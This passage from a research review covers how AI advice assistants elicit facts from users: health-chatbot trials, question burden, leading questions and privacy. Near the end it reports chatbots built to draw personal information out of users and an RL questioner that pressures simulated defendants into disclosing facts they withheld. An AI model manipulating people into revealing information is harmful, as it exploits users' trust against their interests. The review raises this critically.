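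| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants left out information, which helps explain the first drop. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case, and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant given the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

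Two participants with the headache case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent treatment of similar messages, but a doctor would also have asked about the sudden onset. The other symptoms were alarming enough that the second person should have been told to seek urgent care anyway.

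The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing facts. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Some participants limited the conversation by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one apparently held information back to test the model.

The second drop, which came after the model had named a relevant condition, was larger for all three models. A typical conversation contained about two suggestions, and only 34.0% of all suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so participants were not good at picking out the right suggestion.

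Participants named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models had in their conversations. By a rough calculation, if perfect questioning had raised the models' rate to 95% and participants had still named one only half as often, about 48% of final answers would have named a relevant condition. An adviser that finds the decisive fact also has to make clear which explanation it now favours and what the person should do.

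The cases were invented, and participants had all the facts written out in plain words. Someone with real gallstones would know where it hurt without looking it up, and would have a stronger reason to get the answer right. But they would have no written summary to remind them of their medical history.

### Simulated users did better, and differently

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied much less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated users chose the right next step or none did.

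Tests with simulated users were also a poor way to identify which cases real people would find difficult. The simulated results only weakly predicted people's choices of next step and did not predict how often they would name a relevant condition, though these estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do.

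### Guided interviews on a fitness app

In the SymptomAI trial, people described their own symptoms. Breda and colleagues ran it in the Fitbit app in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026, with 13,917 users. They randomly assigned each person to one of five agents:

| Agent | Instructions |
|---|---|
| User-led chat | Stay on health topics and give a list of possible diagnoses |
| Fixed clinical questions | Ask set questions about where the symptom is, when it began, how bad it is, what changes it and existing risk factors, in no more than six turns |
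| Flexible clinical questions | Cover the same ground, but choose the wording and skip what does not apply |
| Free questioning with updates | Choose any questions, and give a list of possible diagnoses at every turn |
| Free questioning, list at the end | Choose any questions, and give the list only at the end |

Each of the four agents that guided the interview was more accurate than the user-led chat, by 27.57% on average. This is good evidence for asking before answering, because users were randomly assigned to agents and had real symptoms.

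The two agents with clinical questions were right 77.51% of the time, compared with 72.07% for the two that chose their questions freely. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.235), but the result doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good. The p-value is consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 14 points in favour of the clinical questions to about 4 points in favour of free questioning.

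An agent counted as right if its first five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant said a clinician had given them. Participants could report this diagnosis at the time of the chat or two weeks later. Only 1,228 people, about one in eleven, gave a diagnosis the researchers could use. Clinicians checked the match for 517 of them, and a language model checked the rest.

This standard has several weaknesses. The clinician may have been wrong, or the participant may have misreported the diagnosis. Some people had lived with a chronic illness for years and may have known which symptoms to mention. Others saw the agent's list before they saw a clinician, so they may have passed on its suggestions. These problems probably affected all five agents similarly, so they cast more doubt on the percentages than on the advantage of guided interviews.

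Breda and colleagues also gave the conversations to clinicians, who wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. SymptomAI's lists were more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). But the clinicians could not ask questions themselves, so this compares how well they and the agent reasoned from the same facts, not how well they interviewed.

An average over thousands of common complaints is weak evidence about any one decisive fact. The fixed questions covered risk factors in general, and the woman with the swollen lips might not count her blood pressure pill as one. In a small test with scripted cases, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that an instruction stopped models from giving home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, but did not reliably make them elicit the decisive facts.

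### People liked being asked

Wayfinding AI is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google researchers trained to ask about a user's situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 Americans discuss a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which was which. In the conversations that participants shared, 87.7% of Wayfinding AI's first replies contained a clarifying question, compared with 8.0% of the ordinary model's.

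Participants preferred Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, the fit of its answers to their situation and its understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose next time. People may appreciate good questions without wanting to answer them every time.

The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so these ratings show only what people preferred.

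Smaller interview studies helped shape the design. In the first, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In the second, the assistant gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered any of them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

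The final version put the questions in the main column and the current answer in a column beside it. The ordinary model used a single column, so any difference in results could come from asking questions, the layout, or both.

In a later randomized study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offered 802 American adults help preparing for a medical appointment and collected ratings from both patients and clinicians. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others used one that first gathered background and then worked through what to expect and what to ask. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

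| Share with a good rating | Minimal instructions | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinician judged the background complete enough | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| Clinician judged every step complete enough | 50.6% | 67.2% |

Both groups of raters scored the structured chatbot higher, but the two groups' ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated. A patient's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot asked enough.

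Clinicians saw only the conversation and its summary, so they could notice that the chatbot had not asked about medicines, but not whether the patient took one that mattered. They also rated only finished conversations, and participants left 42% unfinished. That share was about the same for both chatbots, so the longer structure does not seem to have made people more likely to quit.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

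Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with people who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. One hundred patients completed a text interview up to five days beforehand, and 98 then saw a clinician there. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis.

AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Reviewers also considered the history-taking thorough. They rated the questions about medicines unfavourably in only one case, those about past illness in two and those about family history in four.

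The study had no control arm, so it can't show how much the questions contributed. Some patients might have received an equally good list after writing a single paragraph about their symptoms. The clinicians could also read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, so its suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. AMIE seemed to do slightly better in the 52 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis. Such influence could explain this, but those complaints may also have been easier to diagnose.

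A physician watched every conversation live and could step in if it became dangerous or the patient became distressed. No conversation had to be stopped, but physicians made comments to three patients. In one case, the physician corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. The clinic had already filtered out emergencies, so the results do not show whether AMIE would recognize one on its own. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer.

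Brodeur and colleagues also tracked AMIE's private list of diagnoses through each interview. Lists that ended up right tended to be accurate early on and to improve with further questions. Those that ended up wrong did not improve, yet AMIE's confidence rose in much the same way. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors. It suggests a risk for systems that stop asking once they reach a set level of confidence, because AMIE would have reached that level in many of its failed interviews too.

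### Effects on the doctor's visit

Larger trials have tested chatbots that patients talk to before seeing a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot called PreA. PreA took a medical history in about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist, with suggested diagnoses and tests.

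Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients found communication easier, and specialists found the reports much more useful than the usual ones. But the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so a short paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit.

The trial did not measure whether PreA uncovered facts that the specialist would have missed. The researchers compared the specialists' notes and found no detectable difference in the recorded history, diagnoses, tests or treatment. PreA may mostly have collected information that the specialists would have asked for anyway, a little later. Such a comparison could also miss a decisive fact that turns up in one patient out of a hundred.

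In another Chinese hospital, offering some patients a chatbot before their visit did change treatment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points.

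The chatbot asked patients to describe their symptoms in detail, and doctors reported that those descriptions were clearer. But it also warned about medicines and readily recommended tests. The changes in treatment matched that advice, so they are not evidence that the chatbot elicited new facts.

*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, an October 2026 review by Sorin and Klang, concludes that no study has yet shown AI to help clinicians identify a patient's main concern more accurately. Sorin and Klang propose asking patients separately what they want to discuss, then checking whether the AI asked about it and included it in the summary. This would catch concerns the patient already has, but finding decisive facts that the patient doesn't recognize as important would need another source, such as a pharmacist's review of everything the patient takes.

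### Older models and other professions

All the models in these trials are now out of date. The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and SymptomAI's user-led chat ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. AMIE started on Gemini 2.5 Pro and moved to the faster 2.5 Flash after 50 interviews because patients were waiting too long for replies. PreA used a small version of GPT-4.

Newer models have more medical knowledge and would probably score higher if any of these trials were repeated. It is less clear whether they would close the gap between how well a model does when given all the facts and how well it does with a real person. Even GPT-6 Sol missed most of the private patient's facts in PersonaChatBench, and people may still skip a better model's questions or choose poorly among its suggestions.

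The legal and engineering studies described earlier were further from ordinary use. Most used invented requests or people playing clients, and the study of AI assistance in live requirements interviews did not follow a system through to actual use.

A legal aid programme could run a trial much like SymptomAI's. It would randomly assign applicants to a plain text box, a fixed questionnaire or an AI interview. A lawyer would then interview every applicant in full, without knowing which method they had used, and record any fact that changed the advice. The trial would measure the share of those facts that each method had already found.

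In engineering, researchers could run the check after delivery. They would count the requirements discovered only once customers were using the system, and compare projects that began with an AI interview to projects that did not. For the online shop, they would have to wait until the November sale.

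## The costs of asking: burden, unreliable answers and privacy

The earlier calculations subtracted a fixed amount for the trouble of asking a question, but with real people the downside varies a great deal. A pointless question is more tiring than a useful one, a wrong answer can lead to worse advice than no answer, and a truthful answer can harm the user if the wrong person reads it.

### When people give up

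Drop-out from online health questionnaires varies widely. *The effect of question order on outcomes* reports a trial in which 52% of 7,334 people who had looked online for help with their drinking abandoned the questionnaire. In a study of menstrual health, *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis*, 96.9% of those who answered the first question finished the questionnaire.

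Shorter questionnaires get more replies by post, but length seems to matter less online. *Shortening a survey and using alternative forms of prenotification* cites 56 trials in which shorter postal questionnaires had 64% higher odds of getting a reply. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* (Birkeland, Haakonsson and Möller, 2026) analysed 30 versions of a survey that reached 22,288 Danish men. The shortest versions had a completion rate of 33%, and the longest, with more than twice as much text, had 27%. That gap could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for other differences. Among the men who read the introduction and the case description but later gave up, about two-thirds left at the first page of questions. In the randomized trial reported in *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials*, giving people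 23 or 34 additional questions instead of 10 reduced follow-up by at most about 2%.

Difficulty and relevance may matter more. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes an experiment in which adding twelve easy questions made no significant difference to drop-out, while adding twelve hard ones to an already difficult survey raised it by 6%. In the drinking study, fewer people left when the first questions were about how much they drank rather than their quality of life, probably because they had come to the site about their drinking. The woman with the swollen lips might also leave if the first question is about her grandparents.

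Completion rates don't reveal careless answers. In a 2009 web survey experiment, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak found that people answered later questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly than earlier ones. Someone seeking advice has a better reason to take care than someone doing a researcher a favour, but can also get an immediate answer from another chatbot.

### How many questions people will answer

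In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) let people decide when an assistant should stop asking questions. The 76 participants described photographs for an AI system to recreate. The assistant asked one question at a time, up to 15 per photograph, and participants answered a median of three.

Half of the time, the assistant was a small model trained to recover missing details from simulated users. It produced images closer to the photographs than the untrained model did, even though people answered an average of only 2.8 of its questions, compared with 4.9 of the untrained model's. Its questions and their answers were longer, so people read and wrote more in total, but they finished about a minute and a half sooner. The participants were paid and had the photograph in front of them, so people with a real problem might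 stop earlier or later. Still, if many users answer only about three questions, the question about regular medicines needs to be among the first three.

Counting questions is a crude way to measure burden. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use this formula instead:

cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the assistant could look up the answer. If the dismissed man has said that he worked in Munich, asking which country he worked in has a cost of about 2, while asking when he received the notice has a cost of about 1.

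Two annotators read pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring. When they chose one, their choice matched the formula 75% of the time. Avoidability alone matched almost as often (74%), but the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (57%). The test used only 60 pairs, and the annotators read the conversations rather than answering the questions themselves.

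Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions an assistant could ask simulated customers. With limits of one, two and three questions, the assistant kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement it gained from unlimited asking. A fixed limit is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but in medicine or law the fourth question may be the one that elicits the decisive fact. In those fields, cutting avoidable questions first makes more sense.

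### One question at a time or several

| Format | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One question per message | Each answer affects the next question | The user may leave before the decisive question |
| Several questions in one message | The facts are independent, such as a place and a date | The user may answer only some of them |
| A provisional answer beside the questions | The user wants something to read immediately | The user may act on it without answering |

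People disagree about these formats. Sayres and colleagues showed 12 people two layouts for their health assistant before choosing the final version. Six preferred the answer in a panel beside the questions, four preferred everything in one column, and one had no preference. Some said separate questions felt more like a conversation, while others found a single column simpler. The participants agreed that the provisional answer should be visible without a click.

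Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, recorded complaints about a chatbot that asked several questions at once. One user wrote, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" These complaints are opinions, so they don't show which format gets the most answers. For the dismissed man, two short questions about place and date in one message seem a fair compromise.

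### Answers that follow the question

People often adjust their answers to the wording of a question. In 1975 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported an experiment in which interviewers asked some people whether they got headaches "frequently" and, if so, how often. Those people reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week, while people who heard "occasionally" instead reported an average of 0.7.

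In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In a 1970s experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, nearly 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. Nearly 60% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse statement. So if an assistant says, "You don't take any regular medicines, I assume?", a "no" is weak evidence that the user takes none. Asking "What medicines do you take, including any you have taken for years?" avoids suggesting that answer.

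Language models may tend to ask yes-or-no questions. Shi and colleagues compared ten psychiatric intake interviews by GPT-4o with six by clinicians, all with simulated patients. On average, 77% of the model's questions opened in yes-or-no form, compared with 34% of the clinicians'. The sample is very small, and the clinicians varied widely.

A question's opening words can also mislead, because 41% of the model's questions invited the patient to elaborate, compared with 27% of the clinicians'. The model often added an alternative, such as by asking whether the patient had talked to a doctor about their anxiety before or was looking for help for the first time. That gives the patient more room to answer, but a plain "yes" doesn't make clear which option they mean.

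Yes-or-no questions cover a checklist quickly. The model elicited 22 of 25 facts present in the cases, such as past treatment or alcohol use, while the clinicians elicited 7 of 18. The model was worse at following up an unclear answer. In one interview, it asked about thoughts of self-harm, and the patient replied, "I don't know...not really", then spoke of being tired of everything. The model moved on to a question about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply stayed on the subject for six turns.

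### Why "I don't know" is not "no"

Suppose an assistant asks the dismissed man whether he has a deadline for going to court, and he says he doesn't know. A near deadline is as likely as it was before he answered, so it is still worth asking when the notice arrived. If the assistant records his answer as "no", it will see no reason to ask.

A record can also contain a "no" to a question that nobody asked. Shi and colleagues found this with both kinds of interviewer, about 2.5 times as often per session with the model. Nearly all of these answers were correct, because most patients would have said no. The habit is hard to notice because it causes errors mainly for the rare patient whose answer is yes.

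An assistant should therefore keep different kinds of missing answer apart:

| What happened | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The woman says she takes no medicines | "No", according to her | Check in another way if a mistake would be dangerous |
| She takes a pill but doesn't know what it is | Unknown | Ask for the name on the box |
| She would rather not say | Declined | Explain how the answer would affect the advice |
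| Nobody has asked her | Not asked | Ask, if the answer could change the advice |

### Checking an answer

Restating an answer can expose a misunderstanding, but "So you take no medicines, is that right?" invites another easy yes. Asking for an example requires the person to remember something specific. If the assistant asks the woman to list everything she swallowed yesterday, starting with breakfast, she may mention the pill she doesn't think of as medicine. Examples also help with unfamiliar terms. Someone who can't say whether they were an employee or a contractor can usually describe who set their hours and provided their tools.

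A document is often more reliable than memory for names, dates and amounts. The dismissed man can read out the date on his notice, but the assistant still has to ask when it arrived, because the German deadline runs from the day he received it.

People may also check an assistant's recommendations less carefully after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations then broke a requirement that was still on the screen, such as offering delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be in place within one.

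The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they reviewed the recommendations for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because their recommendations fitted their preferences better and gave them less to change, but the faults were just as serious. Those who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned a subject they had been asked about, and 43% when it did not. Being asked about the installation apparently made them more willing to trust what the assistant said about it.

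A long summary followed by "Is everything correct?" is a weak check at the end of an interview. The assistant would do better to ask the user to confirm the one or two facts its advice depends on.

### When good questions reveal too much

Questioning that gets a patient to mention a medication can also get people to reveal things they would rather keep private. Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with an ordinary chatbot or with one designed to seek personal information. People disclosed much more to the chatbots designed to seek it. More than 90% of those chatbots' users disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people on an optional form.

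The chatbots that asked most bluntly collected the most information, but their users were more likely to say they had given false or incomplete details. One user who wanted career advice had expected questions about skills, "not my name and age". A more empathetic chatbot collected less information than the blunt chatbots but more than the ordinary one. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to say they had lied to it.

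This is encouraging for a medical assistant, because a considerate manner may lead to more honest answers. It also means that users cannot rely on their sense of trust to tell whether a chatbot is collecting information for their benefit.

*RPS*, which uses reinforcement learning to choose prompts, raises the same problem more directly. At each turn, it picks a style of questioning, from inviting the client to talk freely to pressing them about gaps in their story. Its developers tested it on simulated defendants who were based on Chinese criminal cases and instructed to hold back facts that would hurt them. By the end of the conversations, it had recovered the case facts better than any fixed style did.

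The training reward depends on how closely the recovered information matches the case file, whether or not disclosure helps the client. A defence lawyer bound by confidentiality needs to know damaging facts, but the same system working for the other side could ruin the client's case. The developers call for informed consent and supervision by experts. The reward for training a general advice system should also exclude information that a user discloses after refusing to answer.

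### Asking for less, and saying why

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is collected. This principle, data minimisation, fits well with looking for decisive facts. An assistant needs to know where the dismissed man worked and when the notice arrived, but not his name, his salary or his manager's name. If it asks for a photo of the notice, it can tell him to cover everything except the date.

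Screening questions are harder to reconcile with the principle because they collect information from everyone to help a few. A full list of medicines may reveal that someone has HIV or takes an antidepressant, even if neither affects the advice. Asking the woman only about blood pressure pills would reveal less but miss other drugs that can cause swelling. The word "adequate" matters because an assistant that collects too little may give dangerous advice. A reasonable compromise is to ask about all medicines when many could be responsible, then keep only what the advice requires.

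The GDPR also generally requires organizations to tell people why they are collecting their data. The assistant can do this in the question itself: "Some medicines can make the lips swell, even after years of use. What do you take?" The woman then knows why her pill might matter and has a reason to answer honestly. The assistant should not suggest which answer it expects, because "I think a blood pressure pill caused this. Do you take one?" could lead someone to name a pill they stopped taking years ago.

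Users also need to be able to decline a question and still get some help. If the woman doesn't want to list her medicines, the assistant can tell her which kinds can cause swelling and suggest she check with a pharmacist. It should add that she needs emergency care if her tongue swells or she has trouble breathing, whatever medicines she takes.
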